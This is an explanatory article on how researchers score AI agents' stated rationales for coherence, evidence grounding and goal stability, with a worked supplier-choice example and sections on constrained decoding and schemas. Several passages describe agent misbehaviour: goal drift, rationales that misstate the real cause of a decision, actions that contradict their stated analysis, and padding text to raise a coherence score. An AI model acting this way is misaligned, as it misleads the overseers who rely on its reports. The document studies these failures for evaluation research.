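# Scoring the Stated Rationales of AI Agents for Coherence, Evidence Grounding and Goal Stability

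## What a rationale score is and what it could measure

A rationale score is a number or grade that a person or program assigns to an AI agent's explanation of a decision. AI agents now trade in simulated markets, repair software and analyse company data, and most of them produce readable text as they work, including reasons for what they do. Researchers and auditors score those reasons, hoping to learn whether the agent decides well. They most often check whether the explanation is coherent, whether the evidence supports it, and whether the agent keeps to the same goal. What the score measures is less clear, because an agent can give a well-written explanation for a poor decision.

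### The parts of a scored decision

In this field, an agent is a language model that works towards a goal in several steps, using tools such as a search engine or a database. Its trajectory is the full record of one run: the text it wrote, the actions it took and what it observed. Trajectories get long. In *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied 117 trajectories from a research system in which a manager agent plans and hands tasks to a search agent. Many of the raw records were too long for the language models meant to grade them.

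The decision is the point in the trajectory where the agent commits to one option. The rationale is the explanation the agent states for that decision, either before or after making it. Only a rationale stated before the decision can influence it.

To compare many rationales, researchers usually fit each one into a schema, a fixed list of fields (such as the option chosen, the facts cited and the goal) with permitted types and values. Constrained decoding can force a model to follow the schema by giving zero probability to any text that would break it. A scorer then rates each rationale. The scorer may be a person, an ordinary program or another language model, called an LLM judge. The outcome is whatever happens after the decision, and it depends partly on luck.

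*Multi-Agent Debate for Explainable Trading* (2026), for example, has four trading agents argue over a portfolio and scores their reasoning between 0 and 1 for logical validity, evidential support, consideration of alternatives and causal alignment. In one debate, the overall score for reasoning quality was 0.843 in the first round and 0.839 in the fifth. These figures look precise, but it isn't obvious what quantity they measure.

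Definitions vary from paper to paper, but three will serve throughout:

- **Coherence:** the parts of a rationale do not contradict each other, and the conclusion follows from them.
- **Evidence grounding:** information the agent had supports the factual claims in the rationale.
- **Goal stability:** the goal stated or implied in successive rationales stays the same unless instructions or circumstances justify a change.

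### An invented example: the purchasing agent

Suppose a shop uses an agent to choose a supplier. Its instructions are to keep stockouts (occasions when a product runs out) under 2% at the lowest cost. The agent has a file with these figures:

| | Price per unit | Deliveries late |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier A | $10.20 | 8% |
| Supplier B | $10.90 | 2% |

The agent writes that B is late less often (2% against 8%), that B's price is falling, and that full shelves matter most. It chooses B. The file contains no price trend.

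This rationale does well on coherence because its claims don't contradict each other and B is the natural choice if full shelves matter most.

The rationale's grounding is mixed. *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (2025) marks each step of an agent's reasoning 1 if retrieved evidence supports its factual content and 0 if not. A scorer who did the same for each factual claim here would pass the delivery figures and fail the claim that B's price is falling. The price claim would fail even if it were true, because the agent had no way of knowing it. *GroundEval* (2026) applies the same standard to agents in general and does not count a true answer as correct if the agent could not have reached it from the information available to it.

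The agent has also changed the goal. The shop asked for the lowest cost within a limit on stockouts, but the agent's rationale puts full shelves first and omits cost. A single rationale can only be compared with the instructions. To judge stability, a scorer needs a series of rationales, such as those for twelve monthly orders. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, call the corresponding behaviour goal drift, an agent's tendency to deviate from its original objective over time. They measured it from a simulated fund manager's trades because they did not trust language models' own accounts of their goals.

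### Four things a score might track

If the rationale for B gets 0.8, the score could reflect a property of the text, the real cause of the decision, the quality of the decision, or the outcome.

The least a rationale score can measure is **a property of the text**, and some scores are meant to measure only that. In *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025), an LLM judge rates coherence from 0 to 5 by how well a response is structured and organised, and whether it flows. *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) also has a coherence scale, from 1 to 5, but its lowest grade is for thoughts that are illogical and contradictory. Two scores with the same name can therefore measure different things. Even a check for contradictions can be easy to pass. Şenol, Agrawal and Liu (2026), in *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs*, look for contradictions between neighbouring sentences, so any one-sentence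 reply, such as "Choose supplier B" from the purchasing agent, scores a perfect 1.0. They say that a high score shows only that their method detected no local contradiction.

A rationale is **faithful** if it reports what actually drove the decision. Suppose the purchasing agent always picks the supplier listed second in the file. If the rows were swapped, it would pick A and write an equally fluent paragraph about price. The sentence about late deliveries in its original rationale would still be true, relevant and grounded, but late deliveries would have had nothing to do with the decision. Experiments that change the explanation or its supposed cause might reveal this, but a closer reading of the rationale would not.

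A faithful rationale can still contain bad reasoning. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) separates a trace that reflects what the model relied on from a trace whose steps are sound. If the purchasing agent chose B because of the price trend it made up, the rationale is faithful on that point, but the reasoning is bad. (As Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) point out in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, many papers instead call a text faithful when it agrees with its sources and its own earlier steps, which is closer to grounding and coherence.) A cruder failure is an action that does not match the stated analysis at all. *CLQT* (2026), a benchmark for agents that manage investment portfolios, reports this mismatch as its main finding.

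**The quality of the decision** is how good the choice was given what the agent could know when it made it. For the purchasing agent, this depends on how often a late delivery leaves a shelf empty, which the rationale never mentions. A shop with plenty of stock in the back room can absorb most delays. If one late delivery in ten causes a stockout, supplier A causes stockouts on 0.8% of deliveries, well inside the limit, and costs 70 cents less per unit, so B was the wrong choice. If half of late deliveries cause a stockout, the rate is 4% for A and 1% for B, and only B meets the limit. The right choice changes from A to B at the point where one late delivery in four causes a stockout.

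The same rationale can therefore accompany a good decision or a bad one. Deleting the made-up price trend would repair the grounding but would not show whether the decision was good. The agent is also not excused simply because the figure was not in its file. *Prediction and Explanation in a Postmodern World* holds that an evaluator should consider the information the decision maker had or failed to obtain, so an agent that could have looked up the shop's stock records and did not has decided less well.

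**The outcome** of a decision is different from its quality. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) quotes the psychologist Ward Edwards, who wrote, "A decision is therefore a bet", and a person who judges the odds correctly can still lose a bet.

A decision with a sound rationale can still turn out badly. In one case, the agent checks the stock records, finds that half of late deliveries cause a stockout, calculates a stockout risk of 4% for A and 1% for B, and chooses B as the only supplier within the limit. Two weeks later a flood closes B's warehouse, and the shop has no stock for a month. Nothing in the records pointed to a flood, so the decision was still a good one. In another case, the agent chooses B for the well-stocked shop, where A was the better choice, and gives the original rationale with its invented price trend and altered goal. The shop does very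 well despite the poor decision and poor rationale, because B delivers on time all year and, for unrelated reasons, cuts its price to $10.00.

Real models show a similar pattern on problems with checkable answers. Lee and Hockenmaier cite a benchmark on which the rate of unsound reasoning with a correct final answer reached 51.8% for olympiad-level mathematics.

Human scorers find it hard to ignore outcomes when judging decisions. Baron and Hershey gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions, including a bypass operation with an 8% risk of death, and asked them to rate the quality of the thinking from −3 to 3. The physician's decision to operate averaged 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died, although the physician had the same information in both cases. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with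 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending. The average was 1.81 when the patient lived and 0.45 when he died. The gap was smaller but still clear among participants who said that outcomes should not count.

LLM judges use results too. *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (2026) tested how well a judge's trajectory scores separated runs by a later consequence hidden from the judge. Telling the main judge whether the run had succeeded improved that separation by 0.103 on the paper's measure, while hiding all raw tool output made little difference. Knowing the result made the score more informative, but part of that information came from the result rather than the process.

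Baron and Hershey allow evaluators to use outcomes to judge decisions when a run of similar decisions reveals the true odds, or when the evaluator does not know what the decision maker knew, since a bad result is then some evidence of a bad decision. They object to treating the outcome as further evidence once the evaluator already has all the relevant information.

### Why people score rationales at all

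People are interested in grading explanations largely because outcomes are often slow, unclear or expensive to collect. The shop may wait a year to learn whether B was a good choice, and a year may not be long enough to tell. Over 25 deliveries, a supplier that is late 8% of the time has about a 12% chance of a perfect record, and a supplier that is late 2% of the time has about a 40% chance of at least one late delivery. The shop also never sees what A would have done with the same orders.

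Trading agents have the same problem on a larger scale. After a year of results, *CLQT* found that the agent nominally ranked first on risk-adjusted return held that position because of a reliability artefact, and that the most capable agent on the benchmark's wider scorecard ranked in the middle on returns. For other tasks, someone would first have to write down the right answers, and Jia and colleagues note that such labels are expensive and rarely available.

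A final result also reveals little about what went wrong, which is Nwadike and colleagues' main objection to grading models on answers alone. Some faults in an agent's process do not change its final answer at all, and *trajectory-judge* (2026) examines whether an LLM judge can notice them.

### Reliability, validity and correlation

A score is reliable if repeated or independent scoring of the same text gives the same result. Jia and colleagues ran their LLM judges several times on the same trajectories and reported an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Their judge of plan quality was the least consistent, at 0.628. They raised its alpha to 0.814 by using software to rewrite the judge's instructions repeatedly, favouring versions whose scores varied less between runs.

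A score is valid if it measures what its users claim it measures, and a reliable score can still be invalid. Counting the words in a rationale, for instance, is perfectly reliable but nearly worthless as a measure of decision quality. Instructions that make a judge more consistent may not make it more accurate, so the rise to 0.814 does not show whether accuracy improved. Agreement between several judges is also weaker evidence of validity if they tend to make the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that majority votes among LLM judges did not improve reliability as one might expect, because the judges' errors were not independent, and that mixing models from different families under the same prompt did not solve the problem. For example, ten judges who see the purchasing agent's paragraph but not its file could all accept its claim about the falling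 price.

Researchers usually test validity by comparing the score with something they trust more, such as expert ratings of the decision, and reporting a correlation coefficient, r. This is the covariance of the two measures (how far they rise and fall together) divided by the product of their standard deviations. It ranges from −1 to 1, where 1 means the points fall exactly on a rising straight line and 0 means there is no straight-line relation. The square of r is the share of variance, or spread, that the two measures have in common, so an r of 0.2 means they share 4%. At that r, if both measures follow bell curves, a decision in the top half on the score has about a 56% chance of being in the top half on quality, compared with 50% if the measures were unrelated.

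Şenol and colleagues compared coherence with the correctness of final answers for seven models on four sets of questions and found a correlation of r = −0.083, which accounts for 0.7% of the variance. But they had only 28 data points, which were not fully independent, and the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.435 to 0.291. The result is consistent with a moderate negative correlation, no correlation or a weak positive one. Each data point is also an average over hundreds of answers, so an auditor cannot use the result to judge whether a given model's more coherent answers are more often right.

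Luck also lowers r when a score is compared with outcomes. Suppose that decision quality correlates with outcomes at 0.4 and that everything else in the outcome is chance. A score that measured quality perfectly would then correlate with outcomes at 0.4, and a score that correlated with quality at 0.5 would correlate with outcomes at 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2. A score unrelated to quality can also reach 0.2 if the scorer knew the outcomes.

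## Turning free text into fixed fields

The purchasing agent explained one order in one paragraph, which a reader could score by hand. An auditor with a year of orders from a thousand shops needs the same facts from every rationale, in the same place and in a form a program can compare. Turning the prose into fields happens before scoring and can change both the rationale and the score.

### Three routes from text to fields

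The agent can fill in the fields itself as it decides. In *Multi-Agent Debate for Explainable Trading*, each agent returns its reasons and portfolio weights in JSON, a plain-text format that puts every value under a labelled field. The agent's entries are used directly as data, so no second reader can misread them. But filling in the fields becomes part of the agent's task. The trading agents had to state what would change their minds, and an agent will write an answer even if it would not have considered the question unprompted.

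With extraction, the agent writes freely, and a second model copies the content of the finished text into the schema. This leaves the agent's reasoning unchanged, but the extractor can drop a claim, hide a contradiction or add a reason that the agent never gave. *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) found that a second call nearly doubled the number of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Having one model reason freely and then switch to the schema for its final answer added fewer than 15 tokens.

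With direct coding, a second model reads the rationale and assigns a category or score without first recording its contents. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) used a model to mark whether each day's trading rationale mentioned the news. This method is quick but discards the most information. If the data contain only "news: yes", a researcher has to return to the text to find out which news.

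Some studies combine these methods. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller (2026) asked agents to choose experiments to work out which of 20 chemical mechanisms explained a reaction. The agents wrote their reflections and hypotheses as free text between tags. Only the list of mechanisms not yet ruled out and the settings for the next experiment had to be in JSON. LLM judges then scored the reasoning directly.

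### The purchasing rationale as a record

Suppose the shop labels the four figures in its file A-PRICE, B-PRICE, A-LATE and B-LATE. An extractor could turn the purchasing agent's paragraph into this record:

```json
{
  "claims": [
    {"id": "C1",
     "text": "B is late less often than A (2% against 8%)",
     "evidence": ["A-LATE", "B-LATE"]},
    {"id": "C2",
     "text": "B's price is falling",
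     "evidence": ["not stated"]}
  ],
  "stated_goal": "full shelves matter most",
  "cost_comparison": "not stated",
  "decision": "B"
}
```

A program can now look up A-LATE and B-LATE and confirm the two percentages. It can list every claim without evidence and count how many of twelve monthly records leave out cost. It can't as easily check whether the cited evidence supports a claim. If the agent had cited B-PRICE for the falling price, the identifier would be real but the claim would be unfounded, because a single price can't show that prices fell.

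The value "not stated" lets the extractor accurately record that the rationale leaves something out. Without it, a required evidence field would accept only the four identifiers, and the extractor would have to choose one for the price claim, probably B-PRICE. The record would then show a citation that the agent never made, and a scorer who checked only for citations would pass the claim. A required text field for the cost comparison carries the same risk, since the extractor could work out the 70-cent difference from the file and record that the agent had considered it.

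A "not stated" option removes the pressure to invent a value, but invention is still possible, so an auditor still has to compare a sample of records with the original text. Keeping "not stated" separate from "none" also helps, because an agent that writes "I compared no other suppliers" has disclosed something about its decision, while an agent that never mentions other suppliers has not.

### How constrained decoding works

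A language model generates text one token at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software either samples one according to those probabilities or picks the most likely one. Constrained decoding limits which tokens the software can choose from.

The software first converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for which strings of characters are legal. For the purchasing record, the grammar requires an opening brace and then the field name "claims", and after "decision" it might accept only "A", "B" or "not stated". As the model writes, the software keeps track of its place in the grammar and works out which tokens could come next without breaking a rule. It sets the probability of every other token to zero, a step known as masking. It then renormalises the remaining probabilities, dividing each by their sum so that they add up to 1 again:

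p′(token) = p(token) / Z for a permitted token, and 0 for any other

Here p is the model's original probability, p′ is the new one, and Z is the total probability the model gave to all permitted tokens.

Suppose an LLM judge is about to write a score from 0 to 5. It gives "4" a probability of 0.30 and the six valid scores together 0.85. The other 0.15 belongs to tokens such as "four" or "The". Masking removes those tokens and rescales the rest, so the probability of "4" rises to 0.30 / 0.85, or 0.353. If "3" started at 0.20, it rises to 0.235, so "4" is still one and a half times as likely as "3". The mask guarantees that the judge will write a number from 0 to 5, but not that the rationale deserves that number.

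The same arithmetic shows how a missing option produces an invented entry. Suppose each value is one token and, in the evidence field for the falling price, the extractor assigns a probability of 0.70 to "not stated", 0.24 to B-PRICE and 0.06 to the other three identifiers combined. If the schema permits only the identifiers, Z is 0.30 and the probability of B-PRICE rises from 0.24 to 0.80. The record will then probably cite B-PRICE, even though the extractor originally assigned most of the probability to "not stated".

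Accuracy can fall when a model's instructions name one set of labels but its output is restricted to others. Nguyen and colleagues told four models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative" but masked both words, leaving alternatives such as "Good", "Favorable", "Bad" and "Critical". Accuracy was 5.6 to 9.2 percentage points lower than with no mask. The models still classified most reviews correctly, which the researchers found promising for content filters, but the drop is a reason for schema designers to use the same words in the instructions and the list of permitted values.

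### Whether a schema makes the answers worse

Researchers disagree about whether constrained decoding also harms the reasoning. According to Nguyen and colleagues, *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam et al., 2024) found that models were less accurate when they reasoned inside a JSON schema than when they reasoned freely. Several later papers attributed such losses to constrained decoding, while others attributed them to the prompts or to comparisons that changed more than the decoding.

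Nguyen and colleagues try to settle the matter by separating three kinds of constraint. A format constraint fixes the layout, such as a JSON object with an answer field. A validity constraint also limits the content of the answer, for example to a whole number from 0 to 999. A reasoning constraint restricts how the model reasons.

They prove that masking the final answer cannot make a correct answer less likely, provided that certain things stay fixed. The prompt, the requested format and the reasoning already written must be the same with and without the mask, and the schema must admit the correct answer. Let P be the probability that the unmasked model gives the correct answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Masking divides each of those probabilities by the Z for its step, so for an answer of n tokens the new probability is:

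P′ = P / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ)

Each Z is greater than 0 and at most 1, so P′ is never smaller than P. Suppose the permitted tokens have total probabilities of 0.9, 1.0 and 0.8 at three successive steps. The product is 0.72, so a correct answer with a probability of 0.36 rises to 0.50. P′ equals P only if the model gave forbidden tokens zero probability at every step. The guarantee also holds when the software always picks the most likely token, because a permitted token that is the most likely overall is also the most likely among the permitted ones.

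Even with this guarantee, more wrong answers can reach the user in valid form. In the example, the correct answer has a probability of 0.50 under the mask, and every other possible output is a valid object containing a wrong answer. Without the mask, some of those errors would have been malformed text that a program would have rejected.

The guarantee also covers only the answer. A schema that governs the reasoning as well may exclude good lines of reasoning along with bad ones, and Nguyen and colleagues conclude that this could help or hurt. The proof therefore applies to an extractor working from a finished rationale, but not to an agent that has to reason inside the schema, as the trading agents do.

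The researchers gave problems to ten open models with 1.7 to 27 billion parameters and used an eleventh, Qwen3-32B, as the extractor. In the test that most closely matched the proof, the extractor received the same finished reasoning with and without a mask. The task was to join the last letters of four names. Masking the JSON answer improved accuracy by 1.1 to 2.7 points on reasoning from six Qwen models.

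The wider comparison on the same task shows how much depends on where the model reasons. These are the accuracy figures, in per cent, for four of the ten models:

| Model | Reasoning inside JSON, no mask | Reasoning inside JSON, mask | Free reasoning then JSON, no mask | Free reasoning then JSON, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 0 | 2.0 | 53.6 | 71.0 |
| Gemma2-9B | 0 | 43.8 | 42.5 | 56.6 |
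| Qwen3-8B | 75.6 | 79.6 | 72.0 | 76.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 23.1 | 88.9 | 87.6 | 92.8 |

For all four, the mask improved accuracy whether the model reasoned inside JSON or outside it. Some of the unmasked figures are low partly because the marking was strict. For example, the researchers failed a reply if it wrapped correct JSON in the marks that set off code in a chat window. But even with the mask, nine of the ten models did better when they reasoned freely first. The gap for the largest model, Qwen3.5-27B, was only 2.4 points. On school maths problems, which nine of the models attempted, the gap ranged from zero for Gemma2-9B to 12.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B.

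Nguyen and colleagues attribute these gaps to the different prompts and formats rather than to masking, and their evidence supports that. But an agent that reasons in JSON may still make worse decisions, whichever part of the set-up is responsible.

Validity constraints produced the most consistent gains. For Llama3-8B after free reasoning, accuracy was 53.6% with the format constraint alone and 71.0% when the answer also had to be exactly four letters. In one case, a model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a but answered "oya", and the constraint changed this to "oyaa". That correction helps on a benchmark, but an auditor scoring coherence needs to see the mismatch between the working and the answer, which a constrained extractor would remove. A schema for rationales should therefore be able to record the agent's mistakes, and the auditor should keep the original text beside the record.

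Reasoning constraints were less dependable. Forcing models to begin with "Let's think step by step" usually helped on maths problems, but it lowered Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy by 6.6% on competition problems from 2026.

*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) reports worse results for small models. The "tax" is the accuracy a model loses on the same problems when its output format is constrained more tightly. Ray tested three models with fewer than 2 billion parameters on 1,000 short problems each. When the prompt merely asked for JSON, 61.5% of the outputs fitted the schema and 19.7% of the answers were correct. When constrained decoding enforced an answer-only schema, every output fitted, but only 11.0% of the answers were correct. The share of outputs that fitted the schema but gave a wrong answer rose from 49.5% to 88.9%.

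The loss was smaller when answers had to be both correct and readable by software. The share that met both conditions fell only from 12.0% to 11.0%, because many of the correct answers under the looser format came in broken JSON. One of the three models, SmolLM2-1.7B, became more accurate under the schema.

In a second test, Ray asked Qwen2.5-1.5B to turn 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. Every output was valid JSON with or without the mask, but accuracy was 91.5% when the prompt asked for the format and 48.0% when the mask enforced it. In one failure, a request for a 30-minute meeting became an entry for 180 minutes with everything else correct, an error that a format check would have missed.

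Masking alone could not have caused a drop this large if the conditions of Nguyen and colleagues' proof had held. Without the mask, the model wrote a correct entry 91.5% of the time. If the prompt had been the same and the grammar had accepted those entries exactly as the model wrote them, the mask could only have preserved or raised that rate, apart from chance variation. Something else probably differed, such as the prompt's wording or the spacing and field order the grammar required. All 104 failures under the mask had the wrong duration, and 102 had no other error, which looks more like a local fault in the set-up than a general loss of ability.

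The larger test conflicts less with the proof because an answer-only schema leaves no room for working, so the reasoning before the answer may have differed. Two-step arithmetic fell the most, from 32.2% to 5.3%. Under the looser format, only 3.3% of the arithmetic outputs were both correct and readable, which would make sense if the models had been working out the sums in text that broke the format.

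Ray advises developers to let the model reason freely and apply the schema late. Ray's check of this on the calendar task is weak evidence, because a program repackaged answers the model had already given, so the score was bound to stay at 91.5%. The results from Nguyen and colleagues support the advice better. When the last-letter task had eight names, SmolLM3-3B wrote valid JSON 99.8% of the time under a format mask but got no answers right. When it reasoned freely first, its masked answers were right 16.5% of the time. The two papers give different causes for the loss of accuracy, but both support extraction or a late switch to the schema. Neither includes tests of the large commercial models that researchers often use as judges, and these may lose less accuracy.

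### Schemas that researchers have used

The trading agents in *Multi-Agent Debate for Explainable Trading* work from a memo in which every figure has an identifier. In one memo, for example, Apple's 60-day return of −23.3% has the identifier AAPL-RET60. Under the most detailed prompts, an agent numbers its claims C1, C2 and so on. For each claim, it gives the identifiers of its evidence, the type of reasoning, its assumptions, what would prove the claim wrong, the shares affected and its confidence level. The agent then lists the claims that justify each holding's weight.

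An auditor can therefore trace a holding to a claim and then to a figure in the memo. The scorer is instructed to flag any holding above 10% of the portfolio that has no supporting claim, count claims without evidence, and look for citations that don't support their claims. The prompts forbid agents to invent identifiers, and a program can check for invented ones by searching the memo. The schema makes it easier to ask whether AAPL-RET60 supports a forecast for the next quarter, but answering requires judgement.

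The schema can also raise the score. Evidential support averaged 0.51 at baseline and 0.85 with the detailed prompts. The basic prompt already required citations but had no field for numbered claims, and the scorer is instructed to check the evidence for each claim. Some of the rise may therefore come from putting the same kind of reasoning in a format that matches the scorer's instructions.

Yu and colleagues use a much smaller set of codes. They ran trading agents built on 21 language models for 50 days in US stocks and on Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. The coding model marked mentions of news, the agent's current holdings and past prices. A rationale could have more than one mark, so the percentages add up to more than 100. News was the most common mark in both markets, and agents relied on it more in their Polymarket rationales.

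The codes show what the agents mentioned. Yu and colleagues take the overlap between codes as a sign of complex reasoning, but an agent can name three sources in a sentence without weighing any of them. Assigning the codes also takes judgment. One agent said that it was "maintaining solid positions in diversified blue chips", and a coder has to decide whether that refers to the current holdings or merely describes the new portfolio. Without written definitions and borderline examples, two coders could reasonably disagree.

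In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) had two models code the same texts to measure such disagreement. Their agents played repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Before each move, an agent wrote a short rationale. Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku each coded a random sample of 3,194 of the 31,949 rationales. They recorded whether each rationale mentioned how long the game might last (explicitly, implicitly or not at all) and whether it contained a hypothesis about the opponent's type (yes or no).

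The two coders reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.79. Like Krippendorff's alpha, kappa corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders each answer "yes" to 70% of rationales. If they answered independently, they would both say "yes" 49% of the time and both say "no" 9% of the time, so chance agreement is 58%. If they agree on 91% of rationales, kappa is (0.91 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.79. If each coder instead says "yes" 95% of the time, chance agreement is 90.5%, and the same 91% agreement gives a kappa of only about 0.05.

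Payne and Alloui-Cros call 0.79 substantial agreement, but they give one value for both codes, so a reader can't tell whether one was harder to apply. In a rationale they print, an agent notes the 25% chance that the game will end after each round and says its opponent seems likely to defect. The agent refers explicitly to the length of the game, but its prediction of the next move may or may not count as a hypothesis about the opponent's type. Both coding models had played in some of the tournaments, so some of the text they coded came from their own model families.

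Kuroki and colleagues score the quality of four reasoning steps, rather than whether a rationale mentions them. Their judges give each step 0, 1 or 2, with a written definition for every level. For predictions, a rationale gets 0 if it contains a proposed experiment but no account of how the results would differ between mechanisms. A vague prediction, such as that the reaction should speed up, gets 1. A prediction of what someone would observe under each mechanism, such as an early slowdown, gets 2. These definitions leave less to the judge's personal judgment than a scale from "weak" to "excellent".

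The instructions also include a list headed "Do not reward", which the researchers fill in separately for each step. Such a list can name surface features that might otherwise earn marks. For the purchasing agent, these might include length, a confident tone and figures irrelevant to the choice of supplier.

Each judge must return a score, a confidence level, its evidence and a rationale of one to three sentences. The evidence can be a short quotation or a close paraphrase. Requiring quotations would allow a stronger check, because a program can search the agent's text for a quotation and reject one that isn't there, but it can't verify a paraphrase this way.

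### The order of the fields

A model fills in a record's fields in order, so each field can draw on earlier fields but not later ones. Nguyen and colleagues put the reason before the answer in their JSON, and Payne and Alloui-Cros had their agents explain themselves before choosing a move. In *Multi-Agent Debate for Explainable Trading*, the basic prompt puts the justification before the portfolio weights. The more detailed prompts put the weights first, so the agents that write the fullest rationales write them after committing to a decision.

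The field order doesn't necessarily reveal the order of the reasoning. Many models now reason in a separate passage before they reply, so they may have settled both the weights and the reasons before filling in any field. The trading results can't isolate the effect of field order, because the step from the basic prompt to the next one also lengthened each agent's instructions from about 30 lines to about 140 and added several kinds of required reasoning.

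LLM judges have the same problem. The scorer in the trading study is told to count the failures in a rationale and then set scores that match the counts, but its JSON puts the scores first, the counts second and the explanations last. The judges in Kuroki and colleagues' benchmark also write the score before the evidence and rationale. Unless a judge has first done the analysis in a separate passage, it can only use the explanation to justify a score it has already written.

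A direct test would have one judge score the same rationales under both field orders, then compare each set of scores with expert ratings. Until then, putting the evidence first and the score last takes almost no extra work, since programs that read JSON find values by field name rather than position. A program can also check the finished record for consistency with either order. For instance, the trading scorer's rules cap evidential support at 0.70 if any claim lacks support, so a program can flag a record with two unsupported claims and a score of 0.85 without anyone reading the rationale.

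## How coherence and evidence grounding are defined and computed

Once a rationale is in a comparable form, a scorer rates its coherence and grounding numerically. Researchers broadly agree on what these two terms mean, but they compute the scores in very different ways. For example, the purchasing agent's paragraph about supplier B gets a grounding score of 0, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, depending on which of the procedures below the scorer uses.

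### Coherence from keywords

The simplest way to score coherence is to look for words that tend to accompany reasoning. *Agoran* (Chatzistefanidis, Nikaein and colleagues, 2025) does this in a system where agents bargain over shares of a mobile network's capacity. Each agent picks an offer and gives its reasons, and a program scores the reasons before the other agents see the offer. The researchers chose fixed rules over an LLM judge so that a person could audit every part of the score.

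Their formula for logical consistency is:

L = min(1, max(0, 1 − P + B₁ + B₂))

P is a penalty for contradictions, such as a positive and a negative statement about the same thing. B₁ is a bonus for signs of structured reasoning, such as "because" and "therefore", and B₂ is a bonus for mentioning the agent's objectives. The min and max keep the result between 0 and 1.

Every rationale starts with the maximum score of 1, so bonuses can only offset penalties. The purchasing rationale doesn't contradict itself and gets 1 with or without a "because". If the agent also wrote that B is unreliable, the program might deduct 0.2 for the contradiction. If each bonus is worth 0.1, a "therefore" and a mention of full shelves would bring the score back to 1. The goal bonus is also easy to get, because the program checks for references to objectives. "Full shelves matter most" could qualify even though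 the shop asked for the lowest cost.

In practice, L has little influence. It makes up a tenth of an overall coherence score, C:

C = 0.8F + 0.1L + 0.1E

F measures whether the numbers in the rationale are accurate, and E rewards technical terms, varied vocabulary and readable sentences. Four fifths of the coherence score is therefore a form of evidence grounding, and another tenth comes from surface features. This may help explain why the formula and human annotators disagreed about the smallest model. After further training on sample negotiations, the model's coherence score from three human annotators rose from 1.2 to 2.6 out of 5, while its score from the formula fell from 2.06 to 1.53. The two scores clearly measure different things, although the comparison isn't exact because the annotators rated whole negotiations.

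### Contradictions between neighbouring sentences

Şenol and colleagues use a small language-inference model, which reads two sentences and decides whether the second contradicts the first, follows from it or does neither. A program splits each response at full stops and passes every pair of neighbouring sentences to the model. For a response of n sentences, the score is:

1 − (contradictory neighbouring pairs) / (n − 1)

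A one-sentence response, which has no pairs, gets 1 even if it contains no reasoning.

The purchasing rationale, written as four short sentences, has three pairs and no contradictions, so it also gets 1. Here is a worse version:

1. Full shelves matter most.
2. B is late less often than A.
3. B's price is falling.
4. Low cost matters more than full shelves.
5. Choose B.

The fourth sentence contradicts the first, but the program never compares them, so the score is still 1. If the two sentences were next to each other, one of the four pairs would be contradictory and the score would fall to 0.75. Comparing every sentence with every other would solve this problem, but it would take many more comparisons, and each one could raise a false alarm. A response of 100 sentences has 99 neighbouring pairs but 4,950 pairs in all.

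The score also depends on length. One contradictory pair lowers the score of a five-sentence rationale by 0.25 and that of a 100-sentence rationale by about 0.01, so an agent could improve its score by padding. An agent that notices a mistake and corrects it can lose points, because the correction contradicts the sentence before it.

Of the seven models that Şenol and colleagues tested, Phi-2 had the highest coherence score (0.860) but the lowest accuracy, answering 42.6% of the questions correctly. DeepSeek-V3 had the lowest coherence score (0.759) but answered 71.9% correctly.

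### A rubric and an LLM judge

An LLM judge can read the whole rationale at once, so it has a chance of noticing that the first and fourth sentences conflict. In *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs*, the judge receives a user's question, the reasoning written in response and this scale:

| Score | Label | Description of the thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Incoherent | "illogical and contradictory" |
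| 2 | Slightly coherent | "major logical inconsistencies" |
| 3 | Moderately coherent | "somewhat logical", with "noticeable inconsistencies" |
| 4 | Highly coherent | "mostly logical with only minor inconsistencies" |
| 5 | Perfectly coherent | "entirely logical and consistent throughout" |

The scale doesn't define the difference between a noticeable inconsistency and a minor one, so one judge could reasonably give the five-sentence rationale a 3 and another a 4. The researchers tried adding graded examples to the instructions, which might have settled such cases, but dropped them because the judge then favoured reasoning that resembled the examples.

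The coherence scores also clustered near the top of the scale. Reasoning that one model wrote in a single attempt averaged 4.93, and reasoning that several agents had revised in turn averaged 4.96. The same judge's scores for how closely the reasoning followed a set of safety policies differed more, averaging 3.85 and 4.27 respectively. When almost every coherence score is close to 5, the scores can identify a badly muddled rationale but are little help in ranking the others.

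The keyword formula, the sentence comparison and the rubric can all miss factual errors. Suppose the purchasing agent misreads the file and swaps the two delivery rates. It writes that A is late on 2% of deliveries and B on 8%, that full shelves matter most and that it therefore chooses A. The rationale is consistent and its conclusion follows, so it could get full marks on all three. The mistake can only be found by checking the rationale against the file.

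### Counting supported claims

To measure grounding, a scorer splits the rationale into factual claims, looks for evidence for each one and calculates the share with support:

grounding = supported claims / all factual claims

The purchasing record has two factual claims, and the file supports only the one about late deliveries, so the score is 0.5. "Full shelves matter most" states a priority rather than a fact, so it doesn't count.

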